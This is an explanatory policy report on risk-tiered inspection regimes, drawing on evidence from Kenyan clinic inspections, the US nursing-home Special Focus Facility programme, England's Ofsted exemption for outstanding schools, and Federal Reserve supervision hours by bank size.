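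Feedback from inspectors may also have helped. In Exemplars in Global Health's *Kenya shows how clear regulations and regular inspections improve quality*, Jishnu Das, one of the researchers, says the checklist helped staff decide what to invest in. Uninspected clinics had the checklist too, so it cannot explain the gains alone, but talking with an inspector might have made it more useful.

Programmes in other countries that offered clinics feedback and support without sanctions have done less well. One in Tanzania raised a similar safety score by 4.4 points for more than $8,000 per facility, while comparable Kenyan clinics gained 8.8 points for less than $500 each. Another in Nigeria had no effect after a year. These comparisons suggest that the threat of sanctions mattered, although the programmes differed in other ways.

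Better clinics may simply have had more money to spend. Some small private clinics told interviewers that they could not afford to meet certain standards and wanted more time to raise funds. If weak clinics fall short because they lack money, inspecting them more often would do little for them without loans or grants.

### What staff and inspectors thought

*What Lies Behind Successful Regulation* (Tama, Khayoni, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 77 people, including 51 staff at health facilities and five inspectors. Staff described the old inspections as intimidating, like police raids, and said bribery had been common. Most found the new ones fair and friendly. They liked having the checklist in advance, being present for the scoring and seeing the result immediately.

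The prospect of another visit seems to have prompted some improvements. A worker at a small private clinic, who knew what inspectors would ask, said, "where I was failing I try to do some corrections there". Some clinics made improvements and then asked for a re-inspection. None of this suggests that fear interfered with people's judgement, which Bhaskar proposed can happen to auditors, but the interviewers did not measure anxiety.

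Staff at public clinics were less happy. Many of these clinics had no budget of their own and depended on the county for equipment and staff, so repeated low scores demoralised the people working there. Tama and colleagues suggest giving the clinics budgets or sending the reports to the county governments, which control the money.

Closures were the weakest part of the scheme. County officials were supposed to carry them out but often did not, partly because they lived near the clinics' owners or owned clinics themselves. An official from Nairobi took over the job, and closures then took an average of 70 days instead of the intended one day. Some owners may have concluded that the threat of closure was weak.

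The interviews probably make the inspections sound somewhat better than they were, because two of the researchers had substantial roles in running the scheme. World Bank staff checked inspectors' scores at random and made other spot checks, which may have discouraged bribery more than a national programme could.

### What happens once inspectors stay away

The 13-month trial was too short to show how clinics behave after they earn a long gap between inspections, because a clinic that scored above 75% at its first visit was not due for another until after the trial had ended. Inspectors also fell behind schedule, so fewer than two-thirds of facilities had a second routine inspection and only 6% completed the full cycle of three.

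The gains showed little sign of fading quickly. Scores rose by 7 points in markets measured about 10 months after the last inspection, compared with 4 points in those measured after about 7 months. But the first group had also been in the programme longer and had more inspections, which may have offset some decline. Most clinics in both groups still scored low enough to expect inspectors back soon.

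Some of the improvements should last without further visits. A clinic that has installed better lighting or bought a delivery bed will probably keep it, but disinfectant runs out and staff can stop keeping good records. Harrington's model suggests that clinics would spend less on supplies and put less effort into records once they reached the lower tier. A clinic that did so just after scoring 76% could go two years before an inspector noticed. The ministry could measure this effect by randomly varying how long high-scoring clinics wait for their next inspection.

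### Starting with a visit to everyone

The trial gives some support to starting a tiered scheme by inspecting everyone, although it did not compare this with other ways to start. At the first visit, each clinic learns where it falls short, and its owner gets a reason to take later inspections seriously. The regulator also gets a score that does not depend on the clinic's own reports.

Kenya's health ministry also needed to find out which clinics existed. Its list for the three counties had 938 facilities, but researchers found 379 that were not on it and 202 on it that no longer operated. A ranking based on the ministry's records would have missed many clinics, including unlicensed ones that may have been among the most dangerous.

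The cost of inspections looks manageable. The World Bank's *A Global Model for Improved Patient Safety* estimates it at $95 to $165 per visit. At the lower figure, which assumes a larger and more efficient programme, visiting each of Kenya's roughly 9,000 facilities once would cost about $860,000. Finding enough inspectors may be harder than paying for them. In the first round, an average of six full-time inspectors took seven and a half months to reach 90% of the facilities in the inspected markets.

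### After the trial

A Kenyan official quoted in the World Bank case study planned to train inspectors in the other 44 counties and adopt almost everything from the trial. The National Bureau of Economic Research still lists the study by Bedoya and colleagues as a 2023 working paper.

Kenya has since expanded inspections, but not always in the same form. The Kenya Medical Practitioners and Dentists Council (KMPDC), which licenses most health facilities, later issued a checklist for small clinics, *Level 2*. A score of 50% counts as compliant, and clinics scoring 40–49% get six months to improve. The scores are used to decide whether a clinic can register or move up a level, but the checklist does not give high scorers a longer wait until the next inspection.

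In March 2025 the council began a new round of inspections under rules from 2022. By June, inspectors had visited 1,983 facilities, closed 728 and downgraded 301, and 31 people had been arrested, according to Capital News' *KMPDC intensifies health facility inspections to safeguard patient safety* (2025). Closing 37% of the facilities inspected suggests a harsher approach than the one staff praised during the trial.

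Kahenda reports in *Laboratories in the country go unchecked as virtual inspections raise safety concerns* that more than 10,000 facilities that handle patient samples still get no physical inspection. They go unvisited whatever their standards, whereas the trial's rules allowed a long gap between visits only for facilities with a high score.

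## US nursing homes on the waiting list for extra inspection

More than 400 American nursing homes have some of the worst records in their states but are inspected on the ordinary schedule, because the programme that inspects such homes more often is full.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency responsible for the public insurance that covers most nursing home residents. State agencies inspect the homes on its behalf, normally about once a year. Since the late 1990s, CMS has also run the Special Focus Facility programme, which identifies homes with persistently bad records.

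### A line set by the budget

CMS's *Revisions to the Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program* (2022, last amended January 2026) sets out the programme's rules. Inspectors visit a programme home at least every six months, about twice as often as other homes, and try to make the timing unpredictable. If they keep finding serious problems, the penalties must get heavier. For example, CMS might fine a home the first time, and the second time fine it again and stop paying for new residents.

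Inspectors grade each violation, or deficiency, from A to L, and the three most serious grades, J to L, mean that residents are in immediate jeopardy. If inspectors find immediate jeopardy at two inspections, CMS considers expelling the home from public insurance, and homes that are expelled usually close. To graduate, a home must have two standard inspections in a row with no more than 12 deficiencies each and none graded above E. The average home has six or seven deficiencies per inspection, so a home can graduate with nearly twice the average number.

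The programme has only 88 places, a number that CMS bases on its funding for the extra inspections. It once had more than 120 homes, according to *Government outs worst nursing homes* (2007), a news agency story reprinted in the Tehran Times. California and Texas now have six places each, and most smaller states have one.

To find candidates, CMS gives each home points for the deficiencies found in its last two standard inspections and in three years of complaint inspections. More severe and more widespread problems earn more points. The homes with the most points in each state become candidates, with five candidates for every place.

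When a place in the programme opens, the state has 21 days to choose a candidate, and it doesn't have to choose the one with the most points. CMS used to advise states to pick the home with fewer staff if two had similar records. Since January it has advised them to pick the one where more residents fall. Homes report their own falls, and the government report that CMS cites for this change found that they had failed to report 43% of falls leading to major injury and hospitalisation among residents on Medicare. A home that hides falls may therefore be less likely to enter the programme.

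Black and Baldwin warned that an agency may call only as many risks "high" as it has people to handle, and this programme does so openly. Magnolia Ridge in Alabama has the most findings of immediate jeopardy of any home in the country and is on the waiting list. *Nursing Home Inspect* (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017), a database with figures from June 2026, lists 19 such findings there in three years. Alabama has one place in the programme, and in August another home had held it for two years.

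### How long candidates wait

The list of 26 August 2026 in CMS's *Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program* contains 441 candidates. States had already selected eight of them, which leaves 433 waiting. Most had been on the list for less than a year, but about two dozen had been there for two years or more.

A home in Chinle, Arizona, has waited the longest, at 139 months. In that time, at least five other homes have held Arizona's only place for extra inspection. The state may have had good reasons to pass over the Chinle home, such as a lack of other nursing homes nearby, since CMS considers access to care before expelling a home.

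About 50 homes entered the programme in the year before the August list. If states chose at random, a home that stayed on the list all year would have had roughly a one in nine chance of selection. Homes in the programme that are slow to improve lengthen the wait for those on the list. CMS wants every home to graduate within two years, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general for the US health department, but 13 of the 87 homes then in the programme had been there longer.

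### Publishing the list

Until 2019 the public could not see which homes were candidates. On 4 March that year, Senators Bob Casey and Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania wrote to CMS about the programme. Aramanda (2019) replied for the agency on 14 May and enclosed the April list of programme homes and candidates. CMS said there were about 400 candidates, compared with almost 3,000 homes with the lowest inspection rating, according to MDS Alert's *CMS Response Still Vague*.

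CMS now publishes the list every month. NursingHome411's *SFF Candidate List July 2019* (2019) counted 441 candidates that July, the same number as in August 2026. The number barely changes because the list has five candidates for each of 88 places, which makes 440. It would stay about the same if every nursing home became twice as safe, so it doesn't measure how many homes need closer attention.

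Homes are ranked against others in their state, so a home can join the candidate list without getting worse if other homes improve. Managers of homes near the cutoff can't be sure what score is safe, much like the students in Cason and colleagues' inspection contest. A home with an average record has little reason to worry about joining the list, since only the very worst homes become candidates.

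There are two reasons to expect candidates to improve even without extra visits. First, unlike Harrington's upper tier, the programme harms even a home that complies, because CMS replaces its star rating with a warning symbol on its public comparison site. Second, candidates now face bad publicity too, and OSHA's use of bad publicity improved compliance among other employers.

### What studies of the programme can show

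There appears to be no causal estimate of how being named a candidate by CMS affects a home. *An Examination of Special Focus Facility Nursing Homes* (Castle and Engberg, 2010) compared homes in the programme with all other homes, using inspection data from 1997 to 2008 and public quality data from 2003 to 2008. Programme homes had fewer registered nurses and nurse aides, and inspectors cited them more often, including for immediate jeopardy. More of their residents had pressure ulcers or took antipsychotic drugs.

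These results suggest that the programme selects bad homes, but they can't show whether the selected homes were worse than the candidates left waiting, because the comparison group mixed candidates with thousands of better homes. *Differences and Similarities in the 2021 Special Focus Facility Program* (Rhodes, Caprio and colleagues, 2024), a two-page paper, covers a year with 88 places and 435 candidates. Even a detailed comparison of selected homes and candidates would not isolate the effect of selection, because states choose which candidates to admit and may pick the ones they are most worried about.

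More is known about homes that leave the programme. HHS OIG's *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes Has Not Yielded Lasting Improvements* concludes that the programme is not working. Of 495 homes that graduated from it between 2013 and 2022, 318 (64%) had a serious deficiency within three years, according to OPEN MINDS's *Nearly Two Thirds Of Nursing Homes That Graduated From The Federal Program*. Homes that kept their improvements had more staff than those that relapsed.

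This is what Harrington's model predicts for firms that comply only to escape the upper tier. But the 64% is hard to interpret without a benchmark, because serious deficiencies are common in some states. Talbot and colleagues report that in Texas, which has the highest rate, inspectors found immediate jeopardy at 64% of all nursing homes over three years. Candidates that were never selected would be a better comparison group for the graduates.

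Eleven of the roughly 125 recent graduates on the August list were candidates again. One of them, Palm Valley in Arizona, graduated in May and had already been a candidate for three months. Old complaints may partly explain such quick returns, because they count towards a home's score for three years.

If most gains fade, candidate homes lose less by being left out than the programme's rules suggest. HHS OIG attributes the fading to a reliance on fines, which don't require a home to change how it operates. It recommended more use of other penalties and more attention to owners with many bad homes. CMS rejected both recommendations.

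### A comparison that would measure the effect

Researchers could estimate the effect of becoming a candidate with a regression discontinuity, comparing homes on either side of the cutoff in the ranking in the 49 states that have places. In a state with one place, the home with the fifth-worst score goes on the list and the home with the sixth-worst does not, although their scores may be almost the same.

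Neither a home just inside the waiting list's cut-off nor one just outside it would get extra inspections at first, so any difference in care would come from being listed and the threat of being selected for extra inspection. Managers would struggle to control which side of the cut-off their home fell on, because its rank depends on inspectors' judgement and other homes' scores. As with OSHA's cut-offs, the comparison would miss any improvement common to both homes.

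Comparing results before and after 2019 could help separate the effect of the threat of selection from the effect of publicity, provided that homes already knew privately before then that they were candidates. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, since it began less than a year after the first public list. The study would also need several years of data, because few homes are close to the 49 cut-offs at any one time.

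To measure what candidates lose by not being selected, researchers could instead compare homes that were on the list when a place opened with similar homes that were on it when none did. A place usually opens because another home graduates or closes, which has little to do with the candidates.

Either study would need to measure care between inspections. Inspection results alone could mislead, because homes behave differently when inspectors are there.

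### Extra staff while inspectors are in the building

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used payroll records from nearly all US nursing homes to measure this change. They compared staffing around an inspection with staffing at the same home on the same day of the week in the same month. The table gives the average change on the day each response was largest.

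| Measure | Change on the peak day |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by nurses | +10.2 hours |
| Hours worked by nurse assistants | +6.6 hours |
| New admissions | −9% |
| Temporary discharges | +4% |

The extra hours equal about a quarter of the usual gap between weekday and weekend staffing for nurses, and over a third of it for assistants. Homes also brought in more therapists, social workers and dietitians, and relied more on highly trained nurses. Most of the temporarily discharged residents stayed in hospital before returning to the same home. Fewer residents and more staff both make a home look better to an inspector.

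Nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The next day, staffing was back to normal or slightly below it. Vaccination rates also seem to have risen around inspections, but the gain faded within about two weeks as new residents replaced vaccinated ones.

This suggests that the mere presence of inspectors does little for residents. A home that kept up its peak increase of 16.8 nursing hours a day throughout a five-day inspection would add 84 hours of care, or about two weeks' work for one full-time employee. A programme home would get this benefit twice a year and a candidate once, a trivial difference over a full year of care.

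Any larger benefit has to come from what happens after the visit. Chen and Dillender studied 14 kinds of citation and found that some led to lasting improvements in the care concerned, but that citations had little effect when the standard was vague and the fines were low. They found little evidence that a citation at one home improved care at others nearby. A candidate would probably gain more from one inspection that led to citations based on clear standards and backed by high fines than from two that did not.

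The staffing increases were larger at for-profit homes and at homes with poor earlier ratings, and many candidates are homes of this kind. Inspectors may therefore be seeing candidates when they are better staffed than usual, and a home that can call in extra staff might stay off the list.

Even so, the ratings contain useful information. Chen and Dillender used data on 5.6 million nursing home stays. They compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a poorly rated one, because sicker patients may choose different homes. Staying at a home with an above-average inspection rating reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. But ratings explained only about 10% of the variation in homes' effects on mortality. The worst-scoring homes are probably more dangerous on average, but a gap of a few points between a candidate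 and the next home down the ranking is weak evidence of which is safer.

### Rare and predictable visits

Inspections are supposed to be a surprise, but Chen and Dillender cite anecdotes of homes finding out the date. Records of when inspections began are unreliable, so they could not establish whether homes started preparing beforehand. However, temporary discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing, which suggests that some homes knew inspectors were coming.

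The inspection schedule gives homes some warning. Each home must have a standard inspection at least every 15 months, so one that has gone 14 months without an inspection can expect a visit soon. A home that has just been inspected can expect a long gap before the next standard inspection, as can a newly inspected audit firm on the PCAOB's three-year schedule. If managers respond mainly to an imminent visit, a predictable schedule lets them add staff only in the weeks when an inspection is likely. Inspectors can still come at any time in response to a complaint.

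Some states have also fallen far behind on standard inspections. By June 2026, 84% of homes in Alabama and 57% in Virginia had gone at least two years without one, according to Talbot and colleagues. A candidate in Alabama may therefore be waiting for a standard inspection as well as for a place in the programme.

CMS (2026) is trying to free inspectors for riskier homes by spending less time at good ones. Since 8 September, states have used a shorter inspection at qualifying homes, with fewer inspectors and a smaller sample of residents. It takes roughly half as long, but the 15-month limit between inspections still applies, according to PALTmed (2026). To qualify, a home needs the top overall rating of five stars, at least three stars for staffing and an inspection score in the better half of its state.

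States could use the time saved by shorter inspections of well-rated homes to visit candidates for extra inspection more often, even without more places in the programme. But a good rating does not rule out recent problems. Kauffman (2026), in *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal ‘gold trophy’ status*, reported that ten Iowa homes eligible for the shorter inspection had been cited for abuse of residents in 2025 or 2026.

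## English schools exempted from routine inspection

CMS gives well-rated nursing homes shorter inspections, but England exempted its best-rated schools from routine inspection altogether. The exemption ran from 2012 to 2020 and covered state schools that Ofsted, the national inspectorate, had graded outstanding. When inspectors returned, most of the schools they graded lost the top grade.

### How the exemption worked

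The tiers were conduct-based because they depended on the grade Ofsted gave each school, which was outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Outstanding schools were in the lower tier. All other schools were in the upper tier, and Ofsted had to inspect them at least every five years or so.

The *Education Act 2011* gave ministers the power to exempt schools from routine inspection. They used it in *The Education (Exemption from School Inspection) (England) Regulations 2012*, which took effect on 8 June 2012. The exemption covered mainstream primary and secondary schools rated outstanding, the top grade, at their latest full inspection. An outstanding school that left local authority control to become an academy kept its exemption, although it was legally a new school. Nursery and special schools stayed on the ordinary schedule.

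Ministers wanted to spare good schools the burden of inspection and concentrate on weak ones. Baroness Massey called the idea "quite extraordinary and somewhat sinister" in the House of Lords (Hansard, *Education (Exemption from School Inspection) (England) Regulations 2012*, 2012).

Ofsted still checked exempt schools from a distance, using exam results, attendance, staffing data and complaints. The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018) explains that a central team drew up a list of schools to inspect each term, and regional offices made the final choice using local information. Ofsted could also visit after a major change, such as the addition of a sixth form. In 2018/19 it inspected 11% of exempt schools.

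About 3,900 schools were rated outstanding when the exemption began. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) counts 2,900 inspections of outstanding schools over the next eight years. Inspecting each one every five years would have taken nearly 6,000 inspections, so the exemption roughly halved the number. At the audit office's estimate of £7,200 per inspection, that saved between £2 million and £3 million a year, compared with the roughly £44 million a year Ofsted was spending on inspecting state schools.

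Most of the remaining visits went to schools that had given Ofsted some cause for concern, and 71% of them ended with the school losing its top grade. But about 1,400 schools kept their outstanding grade for all eight years without an inspection. When the exemption ended in November 2020, 43% of the 3,400 outstanding schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection, and another 38% had gone between five and ten.

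### What inspectors found

In October 2020, the government announced in the Department for Education's *Ofsted inspection* (2020) that it would end the exemption. Because of the pandemic, routine visits did not resume until September 2021. Ofsted started with the schools that had waited longest.

In the 2021/22 school year, Ofsted carried out graded inspections at 371 previously exempt schools, which had waited more than 13 years on average. Only 17% kept their outstanding grade, while 62% were graded good, 17% requires improvement and 4% inadequate. Ofsted also made 130 ungraded visits to schools with more recent grades. Inspectors can't change a school's grade on such a visit, but at 59% of these schools they doubted that the school was still outstanding.

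Results improved over the next two years. The table uses figures from Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) for all outstanding schools that had a graded inspection. The great majority of these schools had been exempt.

| School year | Schools inspected | Stayed outstanding | Became good | Fell below good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 419 | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| 2022/23 | 579 | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| 2023/24 | 1,214 | 39% | 55% | 6% |

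Over the three years, 30% of the previously exempt schools that had a graded inspection kept the top grade.

### Whether the exemption made schools worse

Amanda Spielman, then chief inspector, said the first year's results showed that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", according to Schools Week's *Four in five outstanding schools lose top Ofsted grade*. The results are consistent with her claim, but they don't show that the exemption made schools worse.

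One reason is that Ofsted had changed what it was looking for. It had not inspected 82% of the exempt schools under either of its last two frameworks, the rules that inspectors use to judge a school. For about a fifth, the last inspection was a lighter type that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. The 2019 framework put more emphasis on the curriculum and made the top grade harder to get, so a school that had not changed since 2008 could still have lost that grade.

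Some schools would also have declined even if they had been inspected, because they had earned the top grade in an unusually good year. Similarly, OSHA listed some workplaces after an unusually bad year.

The higher bar for outstanding is a weaker explanation for the 21% of schools inspected in 2021/22 that fell below good. Among primaries, the share below good was twice the 10% for all primaries at their latest inspection. Among secondaries, it was 21%, compared with 20% for all secondaries. Ofsted warns that the comparison is not like for like, partly because it chose which exempt schools to inspect by how long they had waited. But these schools were supposed to be among the best, so even an average result suggests that many of their grades were out of date.

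Something other than the time since a school's last inspection probably affected the yearly results. Ofsted visited the longest-unvisited schools first and results then improved, which is consistent with schools declining steadily without inspection. But results also improved for schools that had never been exempt. Among good schools that had a graded inspection, the share falling below good dropped from 39% in 2021/22 to 22% in 2023/24.

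Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* collected several explanations. Schools had recovered from the pandemic and become familiar with the new framework, and Ofsted had held events to explain it to outstanding schools. Inspectors may also have become more reluctant to downgrade schools.

Comparing schools inspected in the same year gives the opposite pattern. FFT Education Datalab's *Previously outstanding secondary schools* (2022) looked at 104 secondaries inspected in 2021/22, almost half of which had gone at least 14 years between inspections. The schools with these long gaps had better exam progress than the others, and 35% of them stayed outstanding, which implies that about 15% of the others did.

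A school that had gone 14 years without inspection had passed Ofsted's data checks year after year, while weaker schools were more likely to have triggered an inspection. The length of the gap therefore partly reflects how good a school's data looked, so it is a poor way to estimate the effect of going without inspection and doesn't show that the effect is good.

The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar schools that stayed on the ordinary schedule. The closest comparison comes from ungraded visits to outstanding schools in 2023/24. Inspectors doubted the top grade at 38% of the previously exempt schools and at 26% of those that had not been exempt. The second group includes nursery and special schools, which differ from mainstream schools in many ways. Even if the exemption caused the whole gap, inspectors would still have doubted the grade at about a quarter of the previously exempt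 schools had they never been exempt.

The exemption's effect on pupils' results is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by comparing how results changed after schools were graded outstanding before 2012, when they still expected another inspection, with how results changed after later outstanding grades. The economist Iftikhar Hussain, interviewed in the University of Sussex's *School's out for Ofsted inspections*, says there is little quantitative evidence on whether Ofsted's inspections improve schools.

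A good grade can change behaviour even without an exemption. ISER's *Why a good Ofsted report can be bad for GCSE results* (2023) reports that parents who learned their child's school had a better grade than they expected were about 23 percentage points more likely to reduce their help with homework. Any estimate of the exemption's effect would have to exclude such reactions to the grade.

The evidence that Ofsted lost track of these schools is much stronger. In 2018 it said it could not tell whether exempt schools had become mediocre, according to BBC News' *Ofsted admits some 'outstanding schools aren't that good'*. The schools that fell below good in 2021/22 had been through many rounds of data checks, none of which raised enough concern to prompt a visit. Of the 21 secondaries in FFT Education Datalab's sample that fell this far, 19 also scored below good for leadership and management,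 which is hard to judge from exam results and attendance. Many exempt schools had changed head teacher since their last inspection. Black and Baldwin saw this danger in net low-risk organisations, whose risk score stays low after the management that earned it has gone.

The new grades broadly matched exam results published later, even though inspectors had no recent exam data in 2021/22 because the pandemic had cancelled exams. In 22 of the 26 secondaries that stayed outstanding, pupils progressed at least half a grade per subject further than similar pupils elsewhere.

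The exemption also affected the inspection of other schools. The National Audit Office points out that inspectors who rarely visit outstanding schools have less to compare the others with.

### Rare visits and heavy consequences

A regulator that inspects less often can keep the same average threat by increasing the penalty for each bad result. Suppose inspectors come every four years and a bad result carries a penalty of 10 for the school. If they come every 12 years, the penalty must be 30. A weak head teacher who stays for six years can expect one or two penalties under the first schedule. Under the second, the head has an even chance of no penalty or a penalty of 30. The average is 15 in both cases, but the outcome is less predictable under the second schedule, and the head gets no feedback while waiting.

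The penalties for a poor inspection result were already heavy, and England did not raise them to make up for rarer visits. If Ofsted graded a local authority school inadequate, the government had to order the school to become an academy. The government issued 344 of these orders between April 2016 and October 2017. Governors might also replace the head, and the school would lose funding if parents chose other schools.

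A head at an exempt school could go years without the pressures of inspection and then face them all at once. By 2018 schools got only half a day's notice. Many heads had taken over since the last inspection and inherited the top grade, which a new inspection could lower but not raise. From 2021, heads whose schools had waited longest also knew that they would be inspected first.

There is less evidence on how anxious head teachers were about inspection. In the National Audit Office's survey of head teachers, 84% of respondents considered their latest inspection fair, ranging from 100% at outstanding schools to 51% at inadequate ones. Among those inspected since September 2015, 54% thought the burden of inspection was proportionate and 29% did not. The survey did not measure anxiety, and many heads of outstanding schools were recalling an inspection that had gone well years earlier.

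Individual accounts are more worrying. In *Ofsted's widespread downgrading of British schools*, Newkey-Burden repeats an adviser's account of an excellent primary head who planned to quit because she couldn't face another inspection. Such stories can't show how common severe anxiety is, or whether heads of schools that haven't been inspected for a long time suffer more than other heads.

The most serious case is that of Ruth Perry, head of a Reading primary school that had long gone uninspected when Ofsted downgraded it from outstanding to inadequate. In 2023 a coroner ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. Whittaker reports that Ofsted responded by training its inspectors in mental health, revising how it handles complaints and giving schools longer to correct small safeguarding problems. The ruling is strong evidence that an inspection can gravely harm a person, but one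 case isn't enough to separate the effect of the long gap between inspections from that of the grade and its consequences.

None of this evidence measures whether worry impaired heads' judgement at work. A head could be very distressed by the prospect of an inspection and still run the school well. Bhaskar tried to test the effect of worry on judgement, but with students in a laboratory.

Serious consequences may also affect inspectors' judgement. Frank Norris, a former senior inspector, told Whittaker there was "little doubt" that the reaction to Perry's death had contributed to the rise in schools keeping the top grade. Warren Carratt, who runs a group of academies, thought inspectors had become more anxious about challenges to their decisions. If they are right, attaching more serious consequences to an inspection can make its result less accurate.

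Ofsted's ungraded visits give schools a warning before any penalty. When inspectors doubted a previously exempt school's grade, the school had about a year to improve before a graded inspection. Ofsted reports that most good and outstanding schools with such concerns are still at least good at the follow-up, perhaps because the warning helped them. But this is an easy standard for an outstanding school to meet, since inspectors may have doubted only whether it was still outstanding.

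### Changes to grading since 2024

The government abolished the single overall grade in September 2024, although inspectors still graded separate areas such as leadership and behaviour. From that month, inspectors on ungraded visits judged whether a school had taken effective action to maintain its standards.

A new framework followed in November 2025, and Ofsted's *Main findings* (2026) covers inspections from 10 November that year. Inspectors now use a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional" and report separately on whether a school meets safeguarding standards, as in Ofsted's *St Joseph's Catholic High School* (2026). A safeguarding failure therefore no longer has to lower one grade for the whole school.

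Hussain expected the end of the overall grade to take some pressure off school leaders, particularly if forced conversion to an academy ended too. But he noted that the system still assumes outsiders can reach a valid and helpful conclusion about a school in two or three days.

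## US banks below the size lines for intensive supervision

Researchers have better data on American banks than on English schools because the Federal Reserve records how many hours its staff spend supervising each bank. Those hours are limited, so more time on one bank means less for the others.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016) distinguishes supervision from regulation by the kind of information each uses. Regulation sets rules about things that are easy to measure, such as a bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Supervisors also judge things that are harder to measure, such as whether a bank's risk managers have any say in big decisions, and can press the bank to change.

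### The lines at 10, 50, 100 and 250 billion dollars

The Fed sorts banks mainly by total assets, so its tiers are attribute-based. Eight giant banks have a group of their own.

| Total assets | Group | Typical supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 billion | Community banks | An examination every one or two years, depending on the bank's complexity and rating |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | Regional banks | An examination at least once a year, with one main contact at the Fed |
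| $100 billion or more | Large banks | A dedicated team, continuous monitoring and comparisons with similar banks |

Within each size group, a bank's conduct affects how closely it is supervised. Supervisors rate banks from 1 (strong) to 5, or on a different scale for the largest, and spend more time on those with worse ratings.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act set extra rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital, stress tests and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets a bank can use to meet withdrawals). A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which of the rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

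The Fed made two matching changes, according to the *Executive Summary* of its review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure. In July 2018 it raised the size threshold for its large-bank group from $50 billion to $100 billion. In 2019 it adopted a "tailoring rule" that applied a lighter set of the extra rules to many banks above the new threshold.

### A shared pool of hours

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2021, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022), Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend studied the hours that Fed staff spent on about 770 banking companies between 1998 and 2014. They left out the time that other agencies spent supervising these companies' banks. They also left out companies with less than $1 billion in assets, for which the Fed often recorded hours as a group.

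The average company below $10 billion got 314 hours of supervision a year, or about two months of one person's time. The average company above $10 billion got 6,868 hours, or the time of between three and four full-time supervisors.

In the paper's model, each Reserve Bank, one of the Fed's twelve regional branches, divides a fixed number of hours among the banks in its district. It chooses the hours h for each bank i to minimise

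Σ Wᵢ × Pᵢ(hᵢ), subject to Σ hᵢ ≤ H

Here P is the chance that the bank gets into distress, which falls as hours rise, and W is how much the supervisors care about distress at that bank. H is the total hours available, adjusted in the full model because a larger bank needs more hours to get the same depth of scrutiny. At the best allocation, moving an hour from one bank to another cannot reduce the weighted total. If one bank becomes riskier, or supervisors start to care more about it, the others get fewer hours.

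The records are consistent with this. A bank got fewer supervisory hours when the other banks in its district were larger or had worse ratings, while the workload in other districts made little difference. The same three economists reported in a 2016 post for Liberty Street Economics that when banks in a district got into distress, supervisors cut hours at small banks but not at large ones.

Before the financial crisis, companies above the $10 billion line got close to 40% more supervision hours than their size and rating would otherwise predict. The increase at large banks after 2008 widened that gap, so a company just above the line would have got more than two and a half times as many hours as a similar one just below. The researchers found no further jump at $50 billion.

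### What more supervision achieves

Supervisors spend more time on banks they are worried about, so a simple comparison makes supervision look ineffective. When Eisenbach and colleagues related supervisory hours to a bank's chance of "severe stress" the next year, meaning failure or a rating of 4 or 5, they found no effect. To correct for this bias, they used three instruments, which are factors that change a bank's supervisory hours but should not otherwise affect its risk.

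| Why a bank got more or fewer hours | Banks it mainly applies to | Estimated effect of more hours on severe stress |
|---|---|---|
| How busy supervisors were with other banks in the district | All sizes | −1.9 points |
| Whether the bank was among the largest in its district | Large | −5.9 points |
| Whether it had an examination the year before | Small | −3.0 points |
| All three combined | All sizes | −2.3 points |

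The combined estimate is large, since only 5.3% of banks were in severe stress in an average year. It is the effect of multiplying a bank's hours by about 2.7, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale, although the paper describes it as the effect of doubling them. Doubling the hours would reduce the chance of severe stress by roughly 1.6 percentage points.

Each instrument could be biased for a different reason. For example, a regional slump could keep supervisors busy and weaken banks at the same time. But the analysis controls for each bank's current rating, and the results held up after controlling for lasting differences between districts. The three instruments also rely on different banks, so they are unlikely to all be biased in the same direction.

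The benefit was close to zero for banks with the top rating and about 8 points for those with the worst. Cutting supervisory hours at well-rated banks therefore appears to sacrifice little benefit, provided that the ratings are right.

### The shift to large banks after 2008

After the crisis, the Fed's supervisory staff grew by about half, but smaller banks' share of supervisory hours roughly halved, so the total hours spent on them fell by about a quarter. After adjusting for bank size and rating, hours fell by more than 20% at banks below $10 billion and rose by about 90% at larger ones.

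Eisenbach and colleagues used their model to estimate how this shift affected risk. They compared predicted distress under the actual allocation with predicted distress if large banks had not received extra priority after 2008. The table shows the effect of the shift in percentage points.

| | Banks under $10 billion | Banks of $10 billion or more | All banks, counted equally | All banks, weighted by assets |
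|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe stress | +1.10 | −0.12 | +0.88 | +0.02 |
| Failure | +0.25 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Very low profits | +0.91 | −0.16 | +0.72 | −0.01 |

Out of 1,000 banks, about 820 would be small and 180 large. The shift would put about nine more small banks into severe stress each year and keep one large bank out of it roughly every five years.

This is the clearest measurement of regulatory neglect in any field covered so far, but it is a calculation from a model, not an observed rise in failures. It also provides little evidence about banks just under the line, since the average small bank in the data had only about $3 billion in assets.

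It also does not show that the Fed made a mistake. The researchers warn that average risk differs from cost to society, which depends on how much damage each failure does. If damage is proportional to a bank's assets, the shift made almost no difference overall. If damage rises faster than assets, because a giant bank's failure can bring down others, the shift may have been worthwhile. The researchers do not choose between these views.

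They are more definite about the effect of increasing total supervisory resources. They estimate that distress would have been about 10% lower during and just after the crisis if the Fed had started 2007 with the staff it had in 2014. They also estimate that a 1% increase in the Fed's supervision budget would cost $16 million and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. Matching increases at two other federal bank agencies would raise the cost to $47 million.

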